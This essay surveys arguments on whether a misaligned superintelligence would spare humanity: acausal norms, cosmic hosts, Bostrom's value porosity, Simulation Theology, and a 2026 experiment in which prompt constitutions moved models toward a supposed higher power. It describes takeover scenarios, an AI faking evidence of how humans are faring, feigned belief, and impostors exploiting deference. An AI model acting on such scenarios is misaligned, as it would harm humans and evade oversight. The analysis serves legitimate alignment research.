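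This kind of insurance is more attractive to an AI with a resource-satiable goal. Suppose two AIs each have an even chance of ending up with 90 per cent of the resources or 10 per cent. If they agree beforehand to share equally, each is certain to get 50 per cent, which is also what it would get on average without the agreement. An AI that values every paperclip equally gains nothing. But if the value each AI places on resources rises only with their square root, the agreement raises the average value from 0.63 to 0.71, where 1 is the value of having everything.

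A resource-hungry AI could still gain from such a norm if it expected to be the weaker party more often than the stronger one. Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) gives a reason to expect this. A newly built AI realises that, in a universe 12.8 billion years old, it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence. It models a negotiation with the oldest one and learns that even the oldest couldn't have known at first that nobody came before it. Every superintelligence therefore has reason to commit early to sparing weaker ones. Suppose the stronger party must leave the weaker one a share *s* of whatever is at stake. An AI that expects to be the weaker party in 90 per cent of its meetings can expect, on average, to receive 0.9*s* and give up 0.1*s* per meeting.

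Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, objects that AIs in separate universes couldn't make such a pact. In Alexander's essay, the AIs learn about each other through simulations, but a simulation with even a slight error would drift further from the real universe as it ran, and nobody could compare the two to detect the error. A simpler AI would also fall behind if it tried to simulate a more complex one. This is a serious problem for a detailed bargain. A general rule needs much less information, since an AI might work out that others would want insurance against weakness without predicting exactly what they would do. But if AIs know the rule only in outline, it is unclear who counts as weak.

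### Whether humans count among the weak

In Alexander's story, the stronger AI may leave the weaker one its own star system, where it can pursue its own values and those of its creators. But a misaligned AI's values differ from its creators'. An older power that made this agreement with a paperclip maximizer would protect the paperclip factories, and the agreement would give it no reason to object if the maximizer had killed the humans to build them.

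The story has a separate rule for biological species. The older AI would never have existed if someone had destroyed the civilization that built it, so it demands that other AIs spare any species that might one day build a superintelligence. This rule could protect humans from alien AIs for now, but it loses its purpose once humans have built their own superintelligence. They might still build a second one, but the first would see that as a threat. One reader of *The Demiurge's Older Brother* doubts that the rule would protect even species that haven't built an AI, because an existing AI could make peace with other AIs and conquer those species to prevent new competitors.

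In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander imagines that all the superintelligences agree to merge and give some weight to each other's values. He gives several reasons why the merged superintelligence would care about mortals. Some of the AIs would have altruistic makers and share their values. A species might later build an AI that was fond of its makers and wanted the other superintelligences to have treated them well. Mortals could also become provisional members of the pact by doing what its members wanted in places those members couldn't reach.

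In the running example, humans have built a paperclip maximizer that does not care about them, and they have little left to offer as provisional members. Their protection would therefore depend mostly on how much influence altruistic members had in the pact.

Critch's boundary norms apply to humans more directly. Human bodies, homes and inhabited planets have an inside and an outside, however weak humans are. These norms would also protect more than people's survival, because an AI that needed their consent to enter their homes or change their surroundings couldn't confine them to a sealed habitat, let alone reduce them to stored data.

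A reviewer of Critch's essay *Acausal normalcy* (2023) thinks it is far from clear that a paperclip maximizer that followed acausal norms would be nice to humans. The usual reason to be nice to others is that they will be nice in return, which matters less to an agent with little to fear. Humans may also not be advanced enough to count as "others", or our treatment of animals may already have marked us as defectors whom norm-following agents are free to mistreat. Critch expects norms to allow civilizations time to discover them, which suggests an answer to this last worry. But our treatment of animals also shows how easily a species can exclude weaker beings from the strong norms its members share.

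### What an AI's conduct shows to others

Older powers might care how an AI treats its makers because it reveals what the AI is like. In proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021), Turchin says that alien AIs would judge an AI from Earth by its earlier behaviour. He compares the resulting cooperation to a family in which parents care for their children, who later care for children of their own.

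*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* develops this argument for an AI that doesn't know whom it will meet. If it had destroyed its makers, others might take it for a ruthless maximizer and refuse to deal with it. But sparing them proves little if the AI gives up almost nothing to do so, just as a billionaire's small donation is weak evidence of generosity. More generous treatment is better evidence, so the AI has some reason to give humans a real share of resources.

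Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds, in which case they wouldn't need this evidence. The essay replies that an AI that didn't know which side was stronger would hesitate to expose its own mind, and might not trust what the other side revealed. A greater difficulty is that observers couldn't easily check how humans were doing. The AI might kill everyone and fabricate the records, or alter the survivors so that they always looked happy. If observers expected this, they would ignore the evidence, and the AI would have no reason to provide it. The essay admits that it has no strong answer.

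Even reliable evidence would matter more to some observers than to others. The way an AI treats people who can't resist shows how it might treat a weaker power. A much stronger power has less to fear from the AI, and may care more about whether it keeps agreements with powers above it. Strong powers sometimes object on behalf of the weak, but the essay uses Australia's objections to Japanese whaling to show how limited such concern can be, since animal welfare is seldom the main issue between two countries.

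Humans could also try to tell older powers what to look for in a new AI. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes a message that asks aliens to favour any AI that has treated its creators well, and promises that humans will do the same for AIs that aliens build. Humans could keep this promise only if they stayed in control of their own AI, and then they wouldn't need the aliens' protection. The proposal therefore works best as insurance between civilizations that don't yet know which of them will lose control.

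These arguments, if they succeed, would secure different things for humans.

| Reason to protect humans | Survival | A share of resources | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among once-weak powers | If it covers species as well as AIs | If it covers species as well as AIs | Only if it also limits interference |
| Low cost of sparing humans | Makes any motive more effective | Makes any motive more effective | Little help, because free humans could build a rival |
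| Boundary norms | If human boundaries count | At least what lies within those boundaries | If human boundaries count |
| Conduct as evidence | If observers can check it | Yes, because generosity is better evidence | Only if observers look for it |

### The values of the older powers

Wei Dai, in his exchange with Critch, points out that humanity runs a high risk of losing control of AI and may be typical of civilizations at its stage. If so, most of the parties to any acausal norm could be misaligned AIs that other species created by accident. Such AIs might well want a rule that protects weak AIs from strong ones, but they would have less reason to want one that protects makers from their AIs, and any that had killed their own makers would already have broken it.

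Another commenter expects the parties to be mostly aggressive expansionists, because civilizations that seize resources end up controlling the most. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* similarly suggests that powerful beings tend to want resources because they might not have become powerful otherwise. If 90 civilizations stay in one star system each and ten spread to 1,000 systems each, the 90 have 90 per cent of the votes when each civilization gets one vote, but less than 1 per cent when each star system gets one. Bostrom allows that cosmic norms might reflect preferences weighted by resources or power, though they might instead express ideals the members share.

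Expansionists aren't necessarily hostile to weaker species. Some civilizations might expand to protect others, and most of the matter in the universe probably has nobody living on it. A small altruistic minority could also be enough to save humans, because saving them takes few resources. Suppose altruistic powers have 10 per cent of the weight in a merged set of values, and the rest would lose a billionth of what they want if the AI spared humans. The merged values favour sparing humans if the altruists would sacrifice more than nine billionths of what they want in order to save a species like ours. If the altruists have only 1 per cent of the weight, the threshold rises to 99 billionths. Greenblatt guesses that evolved species would spend a millionth of their resources on such rescues, which is about ten times the higher threshold.

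Dai's point is therefore damaging mainly if altruists have almost no influence, or if other powers actively want humans dead. It would also matter more if the powers kept separate goals and each controlled its own territory, because the altruists would then have to compensate the AI from their own resources and would have no share in its decisions.

### Which kind of newcomer the host would prefer

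In an appendix to his 2024 draft, Bostrom asks whether the host would rather we built an aligned AI or a misaligned one. If the host would have preferred an aligned AI, a misaligned one might be better received if it acted as an aligned AI would. But if the host is happy with misaligned AIs, human extinction might not count against such an AI at all.

An AI aligned with human values would lose little by sharing resources, because those values are mostly resource-satiable. This is why people would take one certain galaxy over a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. Suppose, for illustration, that one galaxy gives people 99 per cent of what they want and a hundred give them all of it. The certain galaxy is then worth 0.99 and the gamble only 0.01. The aligned AI could let others have 99 of a hundred galaxies and lose only 1 per cent of what it cared about, whereas a paperclip maximizer would lose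 99 per cent. Bostrom concludes that if alignment failures tend to produce resource-hungry AIs, the host might prefer that we solve alignment.

The conclusion can reverse if nearly all alignment failures produce AIs with the same goal. Suppose the host consists mostly of paperclip maximizers, and a hundred galaxies are at stake. Another paperclip maximizer would fill all of them with paperclips, while an aligned AI might keep one and let the host use the other 99. The host would prefer the misaligned AI, even though it is resource-hungry.

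This works only if the AIs want the same outcome. If each wants high reward for itself, they have the same kind of goal but no interest in each other's success. Bostrom suggests that the host might then prefer an AI that wanted the existing superintelligences to get high reward.

If alignment failures produce several competing resource-hungry goals, Bostrom thinks the host may again prefer an aligned AI. Suppose there are ten such goals, each equally common among the older powers and among new AIs. An older power then has a 10 per cent chance of sharing a misaligned newcomer's goal, so a misaligned newcomer with a hundred galaxies is worth ten galaxies to it on average. If an aligned AI keeps one galaxy and divides the other 99 equally among the ten goals, each gets 9.9. The older power therefore does better with the aligned AI only if conflict with a misaligned one would waste more than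 1 per cent of the resources. But if the aligned AI kept all hundred galaxies, it would be worth nothing to the older powers. This supports Bostrom's view that the host plausibly cares more about how cooperative a new AI is than about its goals.

Bostrom also warns that a goal we give our AI may be unfair to the host even if it comes from the same range as the goals of existing superintelligences. The host may include supernatural beings, or civilizations whose AIs turn out differently from those of species like ours. It might then want a new AI to represent all its members.

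The host's preference for modest neighbours doesn't protect humans from an AI that is already misaligned. The host might ask that AI to limit itself to one galaxy, and the AI could comply after killing everyone on Earth. Bostrom notes that it may be technically easier to give an AI a resource-satiable goal, or some other property that suits the host, than to align it with what humans want.

### Norms that put other things above survival

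Cosmic norms might give weight to human welfare and still permit human extinction. One candidate norm, for example, prioritizes preventing extreme suffering over adding mild pleasure. It would forbid the AI to keep people in misery, which addresses the worry that survival could be worse than death. But an AI that followed it might conclude that painlessly ending humanity would prevent more suffering than letting it continue, especially given how much suffering humans inflict on animals.

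Norms that keep the peace among powerful civilizations could leave humans unprotected. If giving Earth to a rival power would settle a border dispute, such norms might favour doing so without asking the inhabitants. Respect for boundaries could even stop other civilizations from rescuing humans after an AI takeover. States often object to outside interference in how they treat their own people, and older powers might regard Earth as the AI's territory and its treatment of humans as an internal matter.

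Some powers might not consider death on Earth final. Bostrom points out that if our world is a simulation, the simulator may be able to continue the lives of people who have died in it. Alexander imagines the merged superintelligences doing something similar for people in universes they can't reach, by simulating copies of each person and continuing the copies' lives when the original dies. Powers that expected to continue people's lives in this way would have less reason to stop an AI from killing them.

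## Attempts to make AI systems defer to such norms

A misaligned AI might never work out what older powers want, or might not care. Developers could try to prevent this by designing the AI to defer to those powers from the start, as Bostrom recommends when he calls for AI that is a good cosmic citizen. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) described one way to do this a decade before his draft on the cosmic host.

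### A fallback for developers who run out of time

Most of the goals we know how to program are not ones we would want a superintelligence to have. For example, telling it to calculate as many digits of π as possible would be easy but probably disastrous. Coherent extrapolated volition, the goal of doing what humanity would want if we knew more and had thought for longer, might turn out well, but in 2014 it was far beyond anyone's ability to code. Developers who ran out of time could instead give the AI a simpler goal that made it follow the lead of superintelligences elsewhere, in the hope that some of them had values close to ours. Bostrom calls this a Hail Mary, after the long, desperate pass in American football.

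In the original version, our AI would copy whatever it believed alien superintelligences build. It would seldom know exactly what they build, so it would need a rule for judging how similar a copy was. A crude physical measure could rate a large man as more similar to a cylinder of his own size and mass than to a small man, while people would judge the two men more alike.

In another version, which avoids copying, our AI imagines a message appearing in front of an alien AI, describing our AI's situation and asking what program our AI should run. Our AI then runs whatever it thinks the alien would have sent back. A kind alien would know how to write a program that carries out humanity's considered wishes and might send that, but a selfish one might send a program that serves the alien's own interests. To build this version, programmers would have to define "superintelligent agent" well enough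 for the AI to recognize one in its own model of the world. They would also have to define what such an agent would do in a situation it never faces.

### Porous values

Bostrom's new proposal, value porosity, relies on acausal trade. Programmers give the AI a desire that it can't satisfy alone but that other AIs can help satisfy using very few resources. In his example, the AI wants there to be at least one "cookie" in every region the size of the observable universe, where a cookie is some small object such as a particular one-megabyte file. Our AI can make the cookie for its own region and keep nearly all its resources free for other goals. The desire is porous because, like a sponge, it extends over a large volume but leaves most of it empty. Our AI needs distant AIs to make the other cookies, and in return it can offer them influence over what it does here.

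This would be useful to a distant AI that wanted to help humans. It would know nothing about the particular people on Earth and couldn't reach them, but it could use its influence to have our AI look after them.

Bostrom would mix the desire for cookies with whatever main goal the developers are trying to install. Let *U*₁ measure how well the AI achieves its main goal, and let *U*₂ be the fraction of alien AIs that have built a cookie. When *U*₁ isn't negative, the AI maximizes

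*U* = *U*₁(1 + γ*U*₂) + ε*U*₂,

where γ sets how much the cookies matter, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the AI interested in cookies even if *U*₁ is zero.

Suppose the developers fail, and the AI's main goal is to fill 10¹¹ galaxies with paperclips. If γ is 0.1, raising *U*₂ from 0 to 1 per cent multiplies the main term by 1.001, so the AI would give up about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10⁸, to achieve this. Bostrom supposes that alien AIs capture only 1 per cent of the gain from the trade, that 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have only 1 per cent of the influence within that group. Humans would then get 100 galaxies. Bostrom's own figures, 10⁹ galaxies traded and 1,000 for humans, are ten times higher and don't match his formula. However, even one galaxy is far more than humans need to survive.

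The proposal addresses a weakness in the argument from self-interest, which is that a paperclip maximizer may want nothing that distant powers can provide, for example because it values only the paperclips it has made itself. A desire for cookies would give it a reason to care what those powers want. The formula also limits how much those powers can extract. Even if every alien AI built a cookie, the main term would rise by only 10 per cent, so the AI would never sacrifice more than about 9 per cent of its paperclips.

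But the developers have to instill the desire for cookies in an AI whose main goal they got wrong. Bostrom is thinking of programmers who write an AI's goals explicitly, whereas today's developers train their systems on examples and feedback. A training process that distorted the goal of human welfare could distort the desire for cookies too. The AI would also have to be willing to trade with agents it can never contact, and to expect such trade to go well. Bostrom replies that we may need acausal trade to work out cooperatively whether or not anyone attempts a Hail Mary.

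His calculation also assumes that the alien AIs without human-friendly values are, on balance, indifferent to us. If some of them wanted humans dead, our AI would also give them influence in exchange for rewards. A desire for cookies makes the AI value rewards from distant powers more, but it doesn't make those powers more likely to prefer sparing humans to killing them.

Bostrom's answer is to filter the trading partners. To illustrate, he supposes that AIs modelled on biological brains are more likely to be friendly than AIs bred by computerized evolution. Our AI could then count cookies only from the first kind. A filter that selected AIs with human-friendly values would be better, but he thinks it would be very hard to program.

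### How a cookie can go wrong

The cookie has to be something a superintelligence could guess but a civilization like ours could not. Otherwise our AI might reward civilizations that can't trade deliberately for the cookies they make. The guess doesn't have to be exact, since a superintelligence could easily make 10²⁴ different files if each required no more than a floppy disk.

Bostrom shows why a file containing the human genome would fail as a cookie, even though it seems that only AIs built by a species like ours would know what to put in it. If the universe is small, probably nobody else has our DNA, so nobody else can make the cookie. If it is large enough to contain other species with our DNA, it also contains species with almost every other possible genome, and many of them build AIs that want a cookie containing their builders' genome. An older AI could then write nearly any genome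 into a file and expect that some young AI somewhere wanted it, so the cookie would no longer select partners with an origin like ours.

Choosing how to count the cookies is also difficult. Suppose *U*₂ is the fraction of regions that contain a cookie. If only one region in 10²⁰⁰ has a superintelligence, all of them together can raise *U*₂ by no more than 10⁻²⁰⁰, and our AI will ignore them. If *U*₂ is instead the fraction of superintelligences that have made a cookie, an alien AI can gain influence by creating many copies of itself. In the worst case, this competition would use up all the value that the aliens could get from the influence. Counting only AIs that arose independently would remove the reason to make copies, but an alien AI would still gain influence by preventing rivals from arising.

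Our AI might also get its cookies without giving anything in return. If many young AIs want similar files, older AIs will produce plenty of them whatever ours does. Bostrom suggests counting a cookie only if its maker built it specifically to trade with our AI. To apply that rule, the AI would have to know how many such cookies there would have been if it had wanted something else.

Each of these repairs requires the programmers to define another concept, although the scheme was meant for developers who couldn't define human welfare. Bostrom presents the scheme as a second-best option. He notes that an AI that did what humanity would want on reflection might make such trades anyway, if they were worthwhile.

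Utility diversification, a more general idea in the paper, doesn't depend on aliens. If developers have several candidate goals and aren't sure which is right, they can give the AI a mixture of them. Suppose we value duck-like things but don't know whether that means walking like a duck or quacking like one. An AI told to value both might find something that did both quite well. Because a small share of the cosmos would satisfy most human values, getting the AI to give them some weight may matter more than getting it to give them all the weight.

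### Simulation Theology

A cookie gives the AI something to want from other powers. In the February 2026 preprint *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Josef Habdank of the IT company DXC Technology proposes instead giving the AI a belief about those powers, which he calls Simulation Theology.

He begins with people who have psychopathic traits, many of whom behave well only when somebody is watching. He cites research in which those who believe in an all-seeing God behave much less antisocially, though he acknowledges that the effect varies between groups. In his view, current AI systems comply under supervision and deceive without it, so they need an equivalent of an all-seeing God, described in terms of computing.

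According to Simulation Theology, a "Higher-Level Optimizer" runs our world as a simulation to train humanity for work outside it. Engineers already train robots this way. Thousands of simulated robots attempt tasks, their experience improves one shared neural network, and the engineers install that network in a physical robot. In the doctrine, each human life is like one of those attempts. An AI that harmed humanity would spoil the training, so the optimizer might end the simulation and the AI with it.

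Habdank lists ten elements of the doctrine and explains which loophole each one closes. Human lives must be free and varied to be useful for training, so the AI can't confine people to identical lives or keep them passive with endless entertainment. The AI can never leave the simulation, so it gains nothing by trying to replace humans as the trainees. It can't know exactly what the optimizer measures, which discourages it from gaming the measure. The optimizer can also intervene before things go badly wrong, by nudging quantum events or suspending the laws of physics.

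An AI that believed all this would think it was almost certain to be rewarded for sparing humans and had almost no chance of being rewarded for killing them. It wouldn't need an unusual decision theory, because the simulator could act on it directly. But its goals would have to depend on its own survival or the simulation's. An AI that cared only about paperclips in the real world would act on whatever chance remained that its world was real.

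Habdank calls the proposal a testable hypothesis, but he reports no test of it. He would start by fine-tuning models such as Meta's Llama on scenarios in which the doctrine removes the reason to deceive, and measuring whether they became more honest. Researchers would then look inside the models for the doctrine's concepts. Later, developers would write the doctrine into the principles that guide a model's behaviour, and eventually include it in initial training. The early stages could show whether the doctrine reduces deception more than existing methods do, but not whether a superintelligence would keep believing it.

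### False beliefs and false prophets

Habdank claims only that believing Simulation Theology might make AIs behave better, not that it is true. We may well live in a simulation, but that wouldn't be evidence that humans are its purpose or that AIs can't leave it. Keeping a superintelligence convinced of these details would be very hard. It would probably read Habdank's paper, which explains that he chose each one for its effect on AIs. He accepts that an AI might reject the doctrine in favour of a simpler explanation, or only pretend to believe it.

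He hopes the AI will see evidence for the doctrine in humanity's survival of so many dangers. That evidence is weak, because nobody would be around to notice if we hadn't survived. If the AI stopped believing the doctrine after taking control, its restraint would end when humans could no longer do anything about it. The AI would also have learned that its makers were willing to deceive it about the nature of the world.

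An AI that believed the doctrine might still draw conclusions nobody intended. Under the doctrine, adversity helps humans develop the resilience the optimizer wants, so the AI might decide not to cure a disease. The doctrine also leaves open what happens to the AI once humanity's training is complete. If the simulation would end then, an AI that wanted to survive would have reason to help humans make progress but never let them finish. Habdank expects the AI to help with problems such as climate change, but an AI that doesn't know what the optimizer measures can't tell how much help is too much.

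Anyone who can convincingly claim to speak for the higher power can also exploit the AI's deference. Simulation Theology is especially vulnerable because it teaches the AI to interpret lucky coincidences as interventions. A hacker, a government or a rival AI that controlled what the AI observed could stage such coincidences. The AI might do almost anything in response, since it believes its existence depends on the optimizer. Bostrom's scheme is safer in this respect, because an impostor on Earth can't place cookies in distant regions of space, and the weight γ limits how much of its main goal the AI will give up.

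Developers could reduce the danger by letting deference add to an AI's prohibitions but never cancel one. Evidence that a host wanted mercy could then make the AI more careful with humans, while a demand to kill them would have no effect. An impostor could still stop the AI from doing useful things. If a real host demanded something terrible, the AI would disobey, which most people would presumably prefer.

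### Constitutions written by model delegates

In the 2026 project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a researcher investigated how readily current AI models would side with a supposed higher power if instructed to in a constitution, the developers' term for a document of principles meant to guide a model's behaviour.

The starting point was a 37-clause constitution based on an early one that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had described publicly. Language models played six delegates, who proposed amendments clause by clause. Four represented Kantian ethics, consequentialism, contractualism and virtue ethics. The fifth represented the Kyoto School, a Japanese philosophical tradition that draws on Buddhism, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. A model then combined the amendments into two versions of the constitution, one based on a 10 per cent chance that a cosmic host exists and the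 other on a 90 per cent chance. The 90 per cent version relied openly on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering.

Models from several developers were then given 30 scenarios that language models had based on science fiction, fantasy and Indigenous myth. For each scenario, they ranked three answers, one that favoured human welfare, one that reduced suffering and one that followed the host's norms. The researcher put the constitution in the prompt and ran most tests three times, giving 90 rankings per model for each constitution. The table shows how often five models ranked the host's answer first.

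| Model | No constitution | 90 per cent constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 3% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 11% | Lower than without it |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0% | Little change |

Each of the 30 scenarios accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so Gemini's increase amounts to about five scenarios and Opus 4.6's to only one. Even under the 90 per cent constitution, Gemini ranked the host's side last in 53 per cent of its answers, compared with 66 per cent without a constitution.

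The same document seems to have affected the other models differently. Opus 4.5 put human welfare first 18 points less often, but 15 of those points went to reducing suffering. The two GPT models favoured reducing suffering from the start.

Under the 10 per cent constitution, Gemini put the host first in 3 per cent of its answers, far less often than with no constitution. An agent that weighed probabilities against stakes might have taken a 10 per cent chance of a cosmic host seriously. Gemini may instead have treated the low figure as an instruction to favour humans.

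### Decision theory without the cosmos

The researcher also wrote a constitution that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, but kept the idea that an agent should honour its commitments and choose the policy it would want all similar agents to follow. Under this version, Gemini 3 Pro put the host's side first in 43 per cent of its answers, 25 points more than with no constitution. The difference was even clearer in its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an increase of 26 points compared with 12 under the 90 per cent constitution. Opus 4.6 chose the host only 3 points more often than under the 90 per cent version.

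The researcher concludes that Gemini was responding to the structure of the reasoning, not just to talk of aliens. The results fit that reading, but there is another possible explanation. The new constitution also dropped the absolute priority for preventing suffering, which had pulled some answers away from the host. In a scenario called the Empathy Engine, following the host meant tolerating intense suffering among trillions of simulated beings. Several models did so without a constitution but chose to prevent the suffering under the 90 per cent version. Removing that priority may have made Gemini less likely to reject the host's side. The researcher proposes a useful check, which is to give the models a document of similar length and structure with its reasoning scrambled.

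A separate test used 81 questions that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024, based on Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory favours taking only the closed box, and causal decision theory favours taking both. With the 90 per cent constitution in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory, Gemini 3 Flash's moved 20, Opus 4.5's moved 12 and GPT-5.1's moved 6.

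These shifts show that models can apply a document's style of reasoning to questions it doesn't cover, but not that this reasoning leads them to put the host first. Opus 4.5 moved 12 points towards evidential answers but put the host first only 4 points more often. One version of the open model OLMo 3.1 put the host first more often under the 90 per cent constitution, but its answers to the Newcomb-like questions moved towards causal decision theory, so it can hardly have been following the argument for cooperation.

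The models were also better at criticizing the cosmic host than at defending it. In one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy told to be slightly more sympathetic to the idea had largely given up by about the 24th turn. Two copies of the older Claude Opus 3 drifted into agreeing with each other in grandiose terms before returning to technical questions. When Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 discussed the 10 per cent constitution, Gemini insisted in both runs that it expressed 90 per cent confidence, although the other two quoted the text to correct it. In one run, Gemini never accepted the correction. In a conversation without a moderator, the three models gradually moved from cosmic cooperation to how humans should govern AI. Gemini did recognize the danger of impostors, which it called the "False God Exploit".

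### What the models' answers measure

Three runs of 30 stories are too few to measure small differences between models. The researcher describes the work as exploratory and hasn't put it through peer review. Language models wrote the constitutions and the scenarios, so the results may partly reflect how models respond to model-written science fiction. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and newer models have since replaced the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was closer to the Claude and GPT models than Gemini 3 Pro was, both without a constitution and under the 90 per cent version.

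A constitution in a prompt also influences a model much less than training does. The developers had already trained these models to care about human welfare, and a page of instructions may not override that training. Opus 4.6's resistance might therefore disappear if someone trained it on the same document.

The same project includes follow-up work that could help show how models behave, rather than just what they say. One line of work tests them in games such as the stag hunt, in which two players do best by cooperating but each can settle for a smaller, safer prize alone. Another examines the internal activity of Qwen3-32B, an open model. *Activation Space Viewer* displays this activity for 350 pairs of answers, where one answer follows evidential decision theory and the other follows causal decision theory. An AI coding assistant produced the code and commentary, and the page includes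 a note of caution. If researchers found a pattern of activity for evidential reasoning, they could strengthen it and see whether the model then favoured the host more often. An increase would be better evidence that the reasoning causes the choice.

None of this shows how a misaligned superintelligence would treat humans. The models in the experiment had read a document telling them what to value, and they gave up nothing by choosing one ending of a story over another. An AI that had taken over Earth would act on its own goals, with real resources at stake, and would have formed its own view of whether a host existed. The scenarios also set the host's wishes against human welfare, whereas humans would be relying on a host that wanted them spared, so an AI that never sided with the host in these stories might still spare humans to please such a host.

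The results are more informative about exploitation. Adding a document to the prompt was enough to nearly double the share of answers in which Gemini 3 Pro put a supposed cosmic authority ahead of both human welfare and the prevention of suffering.
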